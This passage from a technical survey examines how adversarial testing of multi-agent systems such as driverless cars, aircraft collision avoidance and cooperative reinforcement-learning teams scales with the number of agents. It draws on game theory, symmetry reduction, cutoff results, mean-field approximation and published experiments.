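Some games guarantee a minimum reward at every equilibrium. Let $U(x)$ be the total reward of all agents for joint action $x$, and let $x^*$ be the best joint action. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, use a condition called smoothness, which Roughgarden introduced:

$$\sum_i u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,U(x^*) - \mu\,U(x) \qquad \text{for every } x,$$

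with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu > -1$. The left side adds up what each agent would receive if it alone switched to its part of the best joint action. At an equilibrium no switch helps, so the left side is at most $U(x)$. Rearranging gives

$$U(x) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,U(x^*).$$

If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 1, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible reward. The same guarantee holds for the average result of agents with low regret.

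The all-or-nothing game is not smooth. When two adversaries pick the wrong action, every term on the left is zero and so is $U(x)$, so the condition would require $\lambda$ to be zero or less. If the reward is instead the share of adversaries that picked the right action, the condition holds with $\lambda = 1/N$ and $\mu = 1/N - 1$. The guaranteed fraction is then 1, so every exact equilibrium is the best attack.

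The tolerance $\varepsilon$ of an approximate equilibrium must shrink as the number of adversaries $N$ grows. An adversary that is wrong with probability $q$ could gain $q/N$ by always being right, so $q$ can be at most $N\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one adversary is wrong is then at most $N^2\varepsilon$. A tolerance of $1/(2N^2)$ is therefore enough to make all of them right in at least half of runs, and it makes the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ equal to $4N^4$. For 20 adversaries with seven actions and a single step, V-learning's formula gives about 4.5 million runs, compared with 4.0 × 10¹⁶ for the all-or-nothing reward. Tuning one agent at a time would take only 121 runs here, so V-learning's guarantee allows for far more runs than this easy problem needs.

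Graded rewards help only if they lead the adversaries towards the failure. In the earlier merging example, two actions together cause the crash, but either one alone increases the smallest distance between cars. If two adversaries rewarded for reducing that distance both drove normally, neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone, so they would stay at this equilibrium and never cause the crash.

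Anagnostides and Sandholm list submodular utility games among the smooth games. These games have diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds less the more the others have already contributed. Failures that need several agents at once usually have increasing returns instead, because the failure occurs only when the last agent contributes.

Barman and Ligett found another exception. They can efficiently compute an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the best total reward when each agent's reward depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total radio interference at a drone. Their result bounds the computing time but not the number of simulator runs needed to learn the rewards.

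### Learning adversaries in practice

Testers usually train adversaries as neural networks, which the guarantees above do not directly cover. Independent adversaries each learn from their own observations and rewards, as in V-learning. Cui and colleagues note that independent PPO, a widely used method of this kind, performs surprisingly well even though each agent's value estimate ignores changes in the other agents' behaviour.

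Other adversaries share information during training through a critic, a network that estimates future reward. In the MADDPG method, each adversary's critic receives the observations and actions of all agents, but the adversary acts only on its own observations. The critic's input grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the network stays manageable, but this does not limit the number of training runs.

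#### One, two and three adversaries

Few studies vary the number of learning adversaries, but *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) does. It uses MADDPG to train adversaries against a controller that follows fixed rules. The adversaries receive a reward when the controller fails, and a second reward gives them goals of their own and penalizes them for crashing. Without the second reward, they ram the system under test.

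Wachi adds three techniques to this basic method:

- **Reward allocation** spreads the reward for a failure over the steps of the run, with more for steps when an adversary was close to the system under test.
- **Contributor identification** repeats a failed run with only some of the adversaries present, to find out which of them caused the failure.
- **Separate storage** of failed and successful runs ensures that training keeps using failures even when they are rare.

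The first test used a simple two-dimensional world and the second used a driving simulator. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs in which the system under test failed. In the driving test, arriving very late also counted as a failure.

| Training method | Simple, 1 adversary | Simple, 3 adversaries | Driving, 1 adversary | Driving, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for failures | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
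| Basic method | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| With reward allocation | 60.8 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| With allocation and contributors | 79.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| All three techniques | 95.6 | 99.2 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

The find rate rose with the number of adversaries for every training method, but failures also became more common when the other agents had no reward for causing them. With one adversary in the driving test, the full method produced 23 times as many failures as these unrewarded agents did. With two, it produced 16 times as many. In the simple world, its advantage fell from 40-fold to 19-fold, partly because its find rate of 95.6% could not rise much further.

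The second adversary in the driving test also raised the failure rate less than an independent second attempt would have. If each adversary had independently caused a failure in 78.1% of runs, at least one would have done so in 95.2%, compared with the 84.5% that Wachi measured. Many of the failures may have needed only one adversary, in which case these experiments provide little evidence about finding attacks that require cooperation.

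Wachi changed both the number of agents present and the number perturbed at once, so the results cannot separate the two effects. They also do not show how the amount of training needed grows with the number of agents. The paper's learning curve is for one adversary in the simple world, where training lasted more than 2,500 runs.

Wachi's reward allocation mattered more than the number of adversaries. In the simple world, it alone raised a single adversary's rate of finding failures from 8.6% to 60.8%. But it works only after a failure occurs, so it helps adversaries learn from failures, not find the first one.

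Identifying which adversaries contributed to a failure takes more runs as the number of adversaries grows. Checking each adversary alone and then every pair takes up to six extra runs per failure with three adversaries, and up to 210 with twenty. With twenty, checking every group of three as well would take up to 1,140 more. Wachi recommends checking only small groups, since traffic accidents usually involve few cars.

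#### Other learned adversaries

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, put three learning cars at a junction. One was an adversary, and the other two were under test, with their networks fixed while the adversary trained. The search perturbed only one car, which made it a single-agent problem and avoided the curse of multiagents. Sharif and Marijan trained the adversary against one of the cars under test and then used it to find failures in both.

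Training from different starting points can also lead to different attacks. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) uses this by training an ensemble of adversaries and then grouping the dangerous situations they produce. When there are only a few equilibria, more attempts improve the chance of finding a good attack. But in the all-or-nothing game, almost every starting point is already an equilibrium, so restarting is no better than random search.

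More recent work has not established how many more training runs an added adversary requires. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an adversarial agent on a simulated motorway with rule-based cars, and measures its effect as a drop in cumulative reward. Liu and colleagues varied the number of perturbed background vehicles and found that the collision rate barely changed.

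## Does it help if the agents are interchangeable?

If swapping two agents never changes the outcome, testers need to know only how many agents take each action, not which ones. For a fixed number of actions, the number of possibilities then grows polynomially with the number of agents.

Suppose 20 delivery drones each send a base station one of seven messages at the same moment, and testers want to find out whether any mix of messages crashes the station's software. If the software ignores which drone sent which message, they need to try each mix only once.

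To count the mixes, draw the $N$ drones as dots in a row and place $k-1$ dividers among them to separate the $k$ messages. Each arrangement of these $N+k-1$ symbols is a different mix, so the number of mixes is

$$\binom{N+k-1}{k-1}.$$

With seven messages, this grows roughly as $N^6/720$ when $N$ is large.

| Perturbed agents | Joint disturbances | Mixes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 28 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 210 |
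| 20 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 230,230 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁸⁴ | 1.7 billion |

At 30 seconds per run, one machine could test every mix for 20 drones in 80 days, whereas testing every joint disturbance would take 76 billion years. Tree search also benefits, because the aircraft settings described earlier allow about 320 first moves in 2,000 runs, enough for all 210 mixes of four agents.

The saving is largest for lopsided mixes. If each drone picks a message at random, any given mix that is as even as possible comes up about once in 3,100 runs, while the mix in which all 20 drones send one given message comes up once in 8.0 × 10¹⁶ runs. Testing each mix in turn reaches either one within 230,230 runs.

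### When identical agents are not interchangeable

Agents that run identical software may still differ in position, history, role or network links. In the earlier merging example, the driverless car crashes if the car in front brakes and the car behind accelerates. If those two cars swap actions, the gap between them widens instead. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which car brakes and which accelerates.

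Testers can still swap everything about two cars at once, including their positions, speeds and memories. This removes only duplicates that differ in the cars' labels, so it reduces the number of cases by a factor of at most $N!$ for $N$ agents. For the five-car table in the left-turn study by Corso and colleagues, treating the four other drivers as interchangeable would cut 5.9 × 10¹⁴ entries to 2.5 × 10¹³, which would still take up about 99,000 gigabytes.

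Similarly, if the base station remembers what each drone sent earlier, two drones with different histories are no longer interchangeable. Over 20 steps, the 20 drones can send 1.1 × 10³³⁸ different sequences of messages. Removing duplicates that differ only in how the drones are labelled divides this by at most 20!, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

Network links can leave even less symmetry. If 20 drones fly in a ring and each affects only its two neighbours, the only rearrangements that preserve the links are 20 rotations and 20 reflections, so symmetry reduces the number of joint disturbances to check by a factor of 40 at most.

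When agents have different roles, testers can count how many agents in each role take each action. Ten cars and ten lorries with seven possible actions each have 8,008 mixes per group, or about 64 million combined. That is far more than the 230,230 mixes for twenty interchangeable agents, but still manageable compared with the 8.0 × 10¹⁶ combinations when each agent is tracked individually. If every agent has a different role, counting by role doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

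### Counting states in model checking

Model checking verifies a system by exploring every state it can reach. Symmetry reduction explores only one state from each group of states that differ only by swapping interchangeable agents. In *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define agents as interchangeable if exchanging any pair does not change the system's overall behaviour. Counter abstraction achieves the same reduction by rewriting the model to store only the number of agents in each state.

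Donaldson and Miller (2006), in *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking Using Generic Representatives*, apply this to a protocol for electing a leader. Each of $N$ processors has a register that holds 0 or 1, and the election ends when exactly one register holds 1. A processor can also be in a third state, "not started". The rewritten model has three counters, $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n_{\text{new}}$, and processors act one at a time:

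1. While $n_{\text{new}}$ is above zero, a new processor picks 0 or 1. The model subtracts one from $n_{\text{new}}$ and adds one to $n_0$ or $n_1$.
2. Once every processor has started, if all registers hold 0, one processor tosses a coin. With probability 0.5 it switches to 1, so $n_0$ falls by one and $n_1$ rises by one.
3. If two or more registers hold 1, one of their processors tosses a coin and switches to 0 with probability 0.5.
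4. If $n_1 = 1$, the remaining processor is the leader.

The original model has $3^N$ states, and the rewritten one has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$.

| Processors | States in the original model | States with counters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 231 |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1,891 |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 |
| 140 | 6.3 × 10⁶⁶ | 10,011 |

With 100 processors, checking the original model took 46 minutes and checking the counters took less than a second. With 120 processors, checking the original model exceeded the 500-megabyte memory limit.

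Counters don't identify individual agents, so the property under test must treat all of them alike. For example, counters can be used to test "exactly one processor becomes leader", but testing "processor 3 becomes leader" requires giving processor 3 a role of its own.

The saving is smaller when each agent has many states. Donaldson and Miller also tested a protocol that lets processes take turns using a shared resource, in which each process has 16 states. With 20 processes, counting reduced 7.1 × 10²⁰ states to 33 million, but with 52 processes, 63 billion states remained after the reduction. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested a file-sharing protocol in which each participant has 32 states. From four participants to seven, each added participant multiplied the original number of states by 32 and the reduced number by about six. The reduced number grows polynomially in the long run, but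 its growth looks exponential while there are fewer agents than states per agent.

Donaldson, Miller and Parker extended the method to systems with several roles in *Language-level Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*. Their example has three master processes with two states each and ten workers with four states each. If we ignore a shared message counter, recording only how many masters and how many workers are in each state reduces 8.4 million combinations to 1,144.

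*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) applies counter abstraction to protocols that proceed in rounds, where each new round needs its own counters. The number of counters stays finite if only a limited window of rounds matters at any time.

### When a small system settles the question for every size

For some systems, checking a few agents can prove that no larger group will fail. A cutoff is a number $c$ such that a property holds for every number of agents if and only if it holds for every number up to $c$, so groups larger than $c$ need no further checking.

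Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, describe robots that each move along their own track. A robot's position sensor can be wrong by one place, and the robot stops when the reading reaches 3. The property to check is that whenever a robot stops, it can be certain that every other robot is between positions 2 and 4. Checking this directly involved 1.3 × 10²⁷ states for 30 robots and 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ for 60, and the check for 90 exceeded the one-hour limit. Because the property compares two robots at a time, the cutoff is two. The two-robot system has 201 states and took less than a tenth of a second to check.

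The proof shows that the two robots can behave in exactly the same ways whether or not others are present. Extra robots cannot give them new behaviour, because each robot either acts alone or takes a step that all robots take together. Extra robots also cannot block any of the two robots' behaviour, because they can always copy the first robot. Cars sharing a road do not meet these conditions, since a third car can force two others to collide.

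Cutoffs also exist for some systems whose agents pass a token, such as permission to use a shared runway. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) derives cutoffs for properties about $k$ agents at a time. The cutoff is $2k$ if the agents form a ring and $k+1$ if every agent can pass the token to every other. A rule about every pair of agents therefore requires checking rings of up to four agents, or fully connected groups of up to three.

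A cutoff can also be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can reach a particular state only if at least 16 agents are present. If that state were a failure, tests with fewer than 16 agents would never find it.

#### Why no method works for all systems

For any single system and safety requirement, a cutoff exists. If the system fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, one agent is enough. The difficulty is finding the cutoff. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that verification for all sizes is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every system whether it is safe at every size. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) notes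 that this is true even if each agent has only finitely many states.

In *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, Esparza (2014) sketches a proof in which a line of agents acts as a computer's memory, as in the earlier PSPACE-completeness proof, except that the line can be any length. A program that finishes uses only finitely many memory cells, so a long enough line will reach the "finished" state. If the program never finishes, no line reaches that state. An algorithm that could check all lengths would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

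The proof depends on agents being able to identify their neighbours. If agents are anonymous and any of them can interact with any other, the number of agents in each state describes the whole system, and checking systems of every size becomes decidable. In these models extra agents cannot prevent a failure, so if some mix of states can lead to one, every larger mix that contains it can too. A finite list of the smallest such mixes therefore describes all the mixes that can lead to failure. An algorithm can build this list by working backwards from the failure until it finds nothing new to add.

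How hard this is depends on how the agents communicate. The table summarises the results in Esparza's survey. The computation required in each case depends on the size of one agent's program, not on the number of agents.

| Communication | All agents start alike | One agent starts out different |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents at a time | Polynomial time | Exponential memory |
| Shared memory without locks | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
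| Shared memory with locks | Exponential memory | Exponential memory |
| Broadcast to everyone | Beyond any fixed tower of exponentials | Beyond any fixed tower of exponentials |

A driverless car surrounded by identical vehicles belongs in the right-hand column, because the car itself is the agent that differs.

Small changes can make the problem undecidable again. Aminof and colleagues report that this happens for agents in a ring if the token carries even a single bit. Letting agents choose both the direction in which they send the token and the direction from which they accept it has the same effect. Safety checking is also undecidable for agents arranged in trees, and *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) looks for restrictions that make it decidable, such as a limit on the tree's depth.

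These methods also need a complete description of how each agent behaves. A tester with only a black-box simulator can simulate small groups of agents but cannot prove that the groups have reached the cutoff size.

### Mean-field approximation

For large groups, testers can replace counts with shares and ignore random variation. Let $m_t$ be the list of shares of agents in each state at step $t$, and let $K(m)$ be the table of probabilities that an agent moves from one state to another when the shares are $m$. The mean-field approximation is

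$$m_{t+1} = m_t K(m_t).$$

With seven states there are seven shares to track, whether the group has a hundred agents or a million.

Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models*, prove that the mean field approximation's error in expected values shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. They also derive a correction that makes the approximation more accurate for small groups. Individual runs vary more than averages do, typically by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 reduces the error in the average by a factor of about 100, but reduces the variation between runs only by a factor of ten.

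An approximation that is accurate over a short period may not stay accurate in the long run, because small deviations can build up. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) explains that long-run error bounds depend on the equations being stable, meaning that the shares return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance.

The standard theory assumes that every agent responds to the whole population. On a network, where agents respond only to those they are linked to, the number of links per agent matters instead of the population size. *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (2024) proves that, under some conditions, an approximation with separate equations for each agent has an error of order $1/d$, where $d$ is the average number of links per agent. In a ring, $d$ is 2 however many agents there are, so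 adding agents does not improve this guarantee.

*Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) shows that the approximation can remain accurate even if all the agents differ. The number of variables then grows in proportion to the number of agents, still far more slowly than the number of joint states.

If the mean-field equations produce a failure, most runs with a large group will probably fail, so testers hardly need to search. But the equations can miss rare failures. In the earlier lane-change example, each driver changes lanes with probability 0.5, and the road jams if at least 90% do so in the same run. In the mean-field equations, the share who change lanes is always 50%, so the equations never produce a jam.

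### What large-deviation theory adds

Large-deviation theory estimates how quickly the probability of unusual behaviour shrinks as the group grows. If each of $N$ independent drivers changes lanes with probability $q$, the probability that a share of at least $a$ (above $q$) do so is roughly

$$e^{-N I(a)}, \qquad I(a) = a\ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$, the rate $I(a)$ is about 0.368.

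| Drivers | Mean-field estimate | Large-deviation estimate | Actual probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.064% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵% |

The estimates are too high by a factor of two to seven, but they capture the exponential decline. With every ten drivers added, a jam becomes about 40 times rarer, so Monte Carlo sampling needs about 40 times as many runs.

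Real drivers react to each other. *Large Deviation Principle For Finite-State Mean Field Interacting Particle Systems* (Dupuis, Ramanan and Wu, 2016) proves a similar result for interacting agents, including cases where several change state at once. The theorem assumes that the transition rates vary smoothly enough with the shares, and that the system meets a condition on how its states connect. It assigns a rate to each possible path of the shares over time, and in a large group the most likely path to failure is the one with the lowest rate. Testers who know the transition rates could therefore search for the most likely failure, as AST does, in a space that does not grow with the number of agents.

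This works for failures that involve a large share of the group, such as traffic jams. But if two drivers out of 1,000 cause a collision, their actions change the shares by 0.2%, which is well within ordinary variation. To find such a failure, testers have to model those two drivers individually and use the mean-field equations only for the surrounding traffic.

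## What have experiments with two to six agents measured?

A few studies have run similar failure searches with different numbers of agents, from one to six. Most of them also changed something else, such as the starting positions or the system under test, so it is hard to infer a growth rate from their results.

### Two and three aircraft

In 2018, Lee and colleagues used AST to test a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Every aircraft in the simulation carried the software. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the software's instructions, so all the aircraft were perturbed agents. Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

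With two aircraft, 18 of 100 searches found a near collision, and with three, 25 of 100 did, even though each three-aircraft search used 1,000 runs instead of 2,000. The third aircraft may not explain the higher rate, because the encounters came from different models. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data. For three, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them all at its centre, so that their paths would cross after about 40 seconds without intervention. Chance could also explain the gap. If searches were equally likely to succeed with two aircraft as with three, two sets of 100 would still differ by at least seven finds about a quarter of the time.

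Lee and colleagues compared tree search with Monte Carlo sampling only for two aircraft, giving both methods the same computing time. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, and Monte Carlo sampling found none. Monte Carlo sampling of the three-aircraft encounters could have shown how much more dangerous they were than the two-aircraft encounters to begin with.

The three-aircraft searches did reveal a kind of failure that cannot occur with two. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. Suppose A must pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft then has one instruction to climb and one to descend. An aircraft with conflicting instructions normally stays level while the others pass above and below it. In the encounters the searches found, all three aircraft had conflicting instructions, so the software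 gave them the same vertical speed, and they approached each other without gaining vertical separation.

The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this failure, and both they and the developers of the older system, TCAS, were working on it. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. The failure has an interaction order of three, so searches with only two aircraft would not have found it.

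### Teams of two to six trained agents

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested five team sizes on one task, Simple Spread, in which agents must cover as many landmarks as there are agents without bumping into each other. The agents learn by Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The agents in a team either share one network (central training) or each have their own (separate training).

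The whole team is the system under test. The search chooses only where the agents start and does not interfere with them during a run. Each starting position has two coordinates, so the search space has four dimensions for a team of two and twelve for a team of six.

Gross and colleagues used a genetic search that begins with 200 random sets of starting positions. It keeps the two sets that led to the lowest rewards, mixes and slightly alters them to make 200 new ones, and repeats. They allowed 1,000 runs per search and repeated each search 25 times. A run counts as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% that the same team earns from random starts, so about 5% of runs in random testing are failures at every team size.

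They also added DisQ, their own method for choosing which starts to simulate. Since the agents share a reward, their networks should predict roughly the same amount of it. DisQ adds up the differences between the predictions of every pair of agents at the start and skips the run if the total is below a threshold. The threshold is set from 25 trial runs so that about one random start in ten passes. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that failed.

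| Team size | Central training, genetic | Central training, genetic with DisQ | Separate training, genetic | Separate training, genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 22.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Genetic search did best with four centrally trained agents, where it produced failures more than five times as often as random testing. With six agents it had no advantage under either kind of training.

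DisQ reduced the number of simulated runs to between 13% and 28% of the budget, but the share of those runs that failed rose in some teams and fell in others. With six separately trained agents, it was the only method that still beat random testing. When Gross and colleagues applied DisQ to random starts instead of a genetic search, the failure rates for separately trained teams were 8.5%, 8.4%, 7.6%, 6.6% and 6.9%, the study's closest result to a steady decline with team size. Centrally trained teams showed no such pattern. DisQ needs access to the agents' networks, so it cannot test black-box agents.

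#### The collapse at six agents

A larger search space does not explain the other results well. Going from two centrally trained agents to four doubled the number of coordinates, but the failure rate tripled. Going from five agents to six added only two coordinates, but the search lost its whole advantage.

Gross and colleagues offer no specific explanation for the result at six agents, but they describe a general weakness of their genetic search. It controls only the agents' starting positions, and the simulator places the landmarks afresh for every run. A set of starting positions can therefore score terribly simply because the landmarks were badly placed. When the search breeds from that set, the new runs score no worse than random ones. In Simple Spread with two agents, the starting positions accounted for only 7.0% of the variation in reward.

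A genetic search may do little better than random testing even with only two agents. In another task from Gross and colleagues, a game in which a knight and a wizard fight zombies, the starting positions accounted for 0.4% of the variation. With a centrally trained pair, the genetic search reached a failure rate of 5.7%, against 5.2% for random testing. If the starting positions matter equally little in a team of six, the search can gain almost nothing by choosing them. Gross and colleagues do not report how much of the variation the starting positions account for with six agents.

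Each team size also has its own trained networks. The 25 repetitions reran the search but not the training, so they don't show how much results would vary between teams of the same size. Another of their experiments suggests that this variation could be large. They trained two-agent teams for different lengths of time and ran the same genetic search on each. The failure rate ranged from 11.5% to 31.6% with central training and from 6.8% to 25.6% with separate training, which is about as wide as the range across team sizes.

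The definition of failure changes too, because each team has its own reward threshold. This usefully removes differences in how often the teams fail from random starts, but the worst 5% of runs may be disastrous for one team and only slightly below average for another. Low reward is also an imperfect sign of danger in this task. In centrally trained teams, agents collided in 22% of failed runs and 16% of the others.

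The search settings may suit some team sizes better than others. With a population of 200, a budget of 1,000 runs allows one random generation and four bred ones. For four centrally trained agents, the overall failure rate was 27.2%, so about 33% of the runs in the bred generations must have failed. Four generations may be too few to search twelve coordinates, and Gross and colleagues did not vary the budget or the population with team size.

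One experiment could separate the growth of the search space from these other causes. Testers would take a single trained team of six and keep the landmarks in place. They would search over one agent's starting position with the other five fixed, then over two agents' positions, and so on up to six, with random testing at each stage for comparison. If the search beats random testing with one or two free positions and gradually loses its advantage as more are freed, the size of the space is probably the cause. If it does no better than random testing even with one, something else is the cause. Repeating the six-agent search with 10,000 runs would show whether more runs restore the advantage, and repeating everything with several trained teams would show how much the results depend on the team.

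### One, two and four adversarial cars

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a fair comparison because it used the same driving software throughout. It searched for collisions on 80 simulated routes with one, two or four adversarial cars. Each search had 180 seconds on one graphics processor. The search chose each car's steering and acceleration at 80 steps, so the search space had 160, 320 or 640 dimensions.

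Their method, KING, uses a simple mathematical model of how cars move to calculate which changes in steering and acceleration would bring an adversary closer to the driverless car. They compared it with methods that need no such model, including CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts its sampling distribution as the search proceeds, and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which inputs look promising. The table gives the share of searches that found a collision and, in brackets, the average computing time needed to find one on half of the routes.

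| Method | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% (9.3 s) | 68.8% (7.4 s) | 68.8% (15.2 s) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% (11.9 s) | 68.8% (10.0 s) | 63.8% (22.1 s) |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% (9.3 s) | 75.0% (6.7 s) | 62.5% (9.4 s) |
| KING | 86.3% (10.0 s) | 82.5% (7.0 s) | 78.8% (6.4 s) |

None of these figures resembles exponential growth. Random search did as well in 640 dimensions as in 320, although it took twice as long to reach half the routes. KING reached half the routes faster with four cars than with one, but failed on slightly more routes overall.

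Hanselmann and colleagues explain that two adversarial cars were often the easiest case for the methods without a motion model because a second car makes it more likely that one is close enough to hit the driverless car. With four, the search more often produces invalid scenarios, because a collision counts only if every adversary stays on the road and none of them hits another. The extra effort therefore comes from keeping the additional cars on the road and away from each other. We can learn little from this about failures that need several cars, since the search aims to bring only the nearest adversary closer and one car is enough for a collision.

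The comparison is uncertain because the total number of cars rose with the number of perturbed cars, and the requirement that all adversaries behave became stricter with each one added. KING's decline from 86.3% to 78.8% is also a difference of only six routes out of 80.

### Perturbing more members of the same team

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained teams in the computer game StarCraft. They kept the number of agents constant and changed only how many the search perturbed, adding small errors to what one or two team members observed.

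At every step, the method looks for the agents whose mistakes would harm the team most, and for the actions that would do the most damage. It tests candidates on a neural network trained to predict the team's future reward, so this part of the search needs no simulator runs. It then alters the chosen agents' observations to push them towards those actions. The table gives the percentage of runs won by teams trained with the QMIX method, and each figure is based on 32 runs.

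| Team | None perturbed | One perturbed | Two perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight marines | 97 | 84 | 29 |
| Two stalkers and three zealots | 97 | 52 | 10 |
| Three stalkers and five zealots | 90 | 32 | 0 |

The second perturbed agent did more damage than the first. If each had reduced the marines' chance of winning by the same factor, the team would have won about 73% of its runs, but it won only 29%. Crowding cannot explain this, because the team's size did not change. All three teams still won at least 90% of their runs when two agents had random errors in their observations, so the damage came from the search.

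This result differs from Wachi's driving test, where a second adversarial car added less than an independent second attempt would have. This is possibly because a StarCraft team can withstand mistakes by one member but not by two at once, whereas a single car is enough to cause a crash.

Zhou and Liu also trained an adversary to alter the observations of every team member. It did little more damage than random errors, which they attribute to the exponential growth of the joint observation space. They did not test that explanation by training the adversary on teams of different sizes. The adversary may also have been weaker because they trained it to perturb the whole team but then let it perturb only one or two members.

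The experiment measures how much damage a search can do, not how long the search takes. The paper does not report how the number of simulator runs needed for a first defeat changes when two agents are perturbed instead of one.

### Smaller comparisons

The 2019 pedestrian-crossing study by Koren and colleagues reports the number of simulator steps used with one pedestrian and with two. Adding the second pedestrian more than tripled the steps for tree search, but raised them only from 800,000 to 1 million for the learned adversary. The learned adversary also found a much more likely collision than tree search did, partly because tree search's random seeds tied the two pedestrians' movements together.

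*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares one testing agent with several that do not collaborate. With several agents, failures rose from 12 to 14 per 100 scenarios on a motorway and from 38 to 58 at a roundabout, while the variety of failures barely changed. Two independent attempts at the single agent's success rate would have found a failure in about 23 and 62 of every 100 scenarios, so adding agents helped less than a second attempt would have.

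*AED* (2025) describes experiments with two and three adversarial vehicles, each trained for 10 million steps and repeated with three random seeds. The find rates can be compared because the training was equal, but the experiments do not measure how much more training a third vehicle needs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses two other vehicles throughout, and cites earlier studies as evidence that two are enough to test a driverless car effectively. Its search changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a time. With six behaviours per vehicle, this gives 12 options at each step, instead of the 36 there would be if both vehicles changed at once. Each added vehicle would bring only six more options, so the search would be easy to extend. As it stands, it cannot find failures that require more than two other vehicles.

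### What a fair comparison requires

The next table lists what else changed with the number of perturbed agents in each study, including the two- and five-car tests by Corso and colleagues. For Gross and colleagues, the perturbed agents are those whose starting positions the search chose.

| Study | Perturbed agents | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2, 3 | 18%, 25% of searches found a near collision | Starting positions, runs per search, aircraft present |
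| Koren and colleagues | 1, 2 | 0.8, 1.0 million steps for the learned adversary | Pedestrians present |
| Wachi, driving test | 1, 2 | 78.1%, 84.5% of runs failed | Cars present |
| Corso and colleagues | 1, 4 | 16.7%, 22.2% of runs failed | Starting positions, search method, cars present |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, KING | 1, 2, 4 | 86.3%, 82.5%, 78.8% of searches found a collision | Cars present, conditions for a valid collision |
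| Zhou and Liu, eight marines | 1, 2 | Team won 84%, 29% of runs | Nothing |
| Gross and colleagues, central training | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8.7%, 20.7%, 27.2%, 19.2%, 5.2% of runs failed | System under test, reward threshold, agents present |

A fair test would change only the number of perturbed agents. Testers could put a driverless car on a road with six other cars and perturb one of the six, then two, and so on, running a separate Monte Carlo baseline for each count. The cars' starting positions, the driving software and the definition of failure would stay the same.

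The searches also need to run until they find a failure, or at least have a large enough budget that most of them find one. The share of searches that find a failure within a fixed budget does not show how many more runs are needed when an agent is added. The total number of runs should include those from unsuccessful searches.

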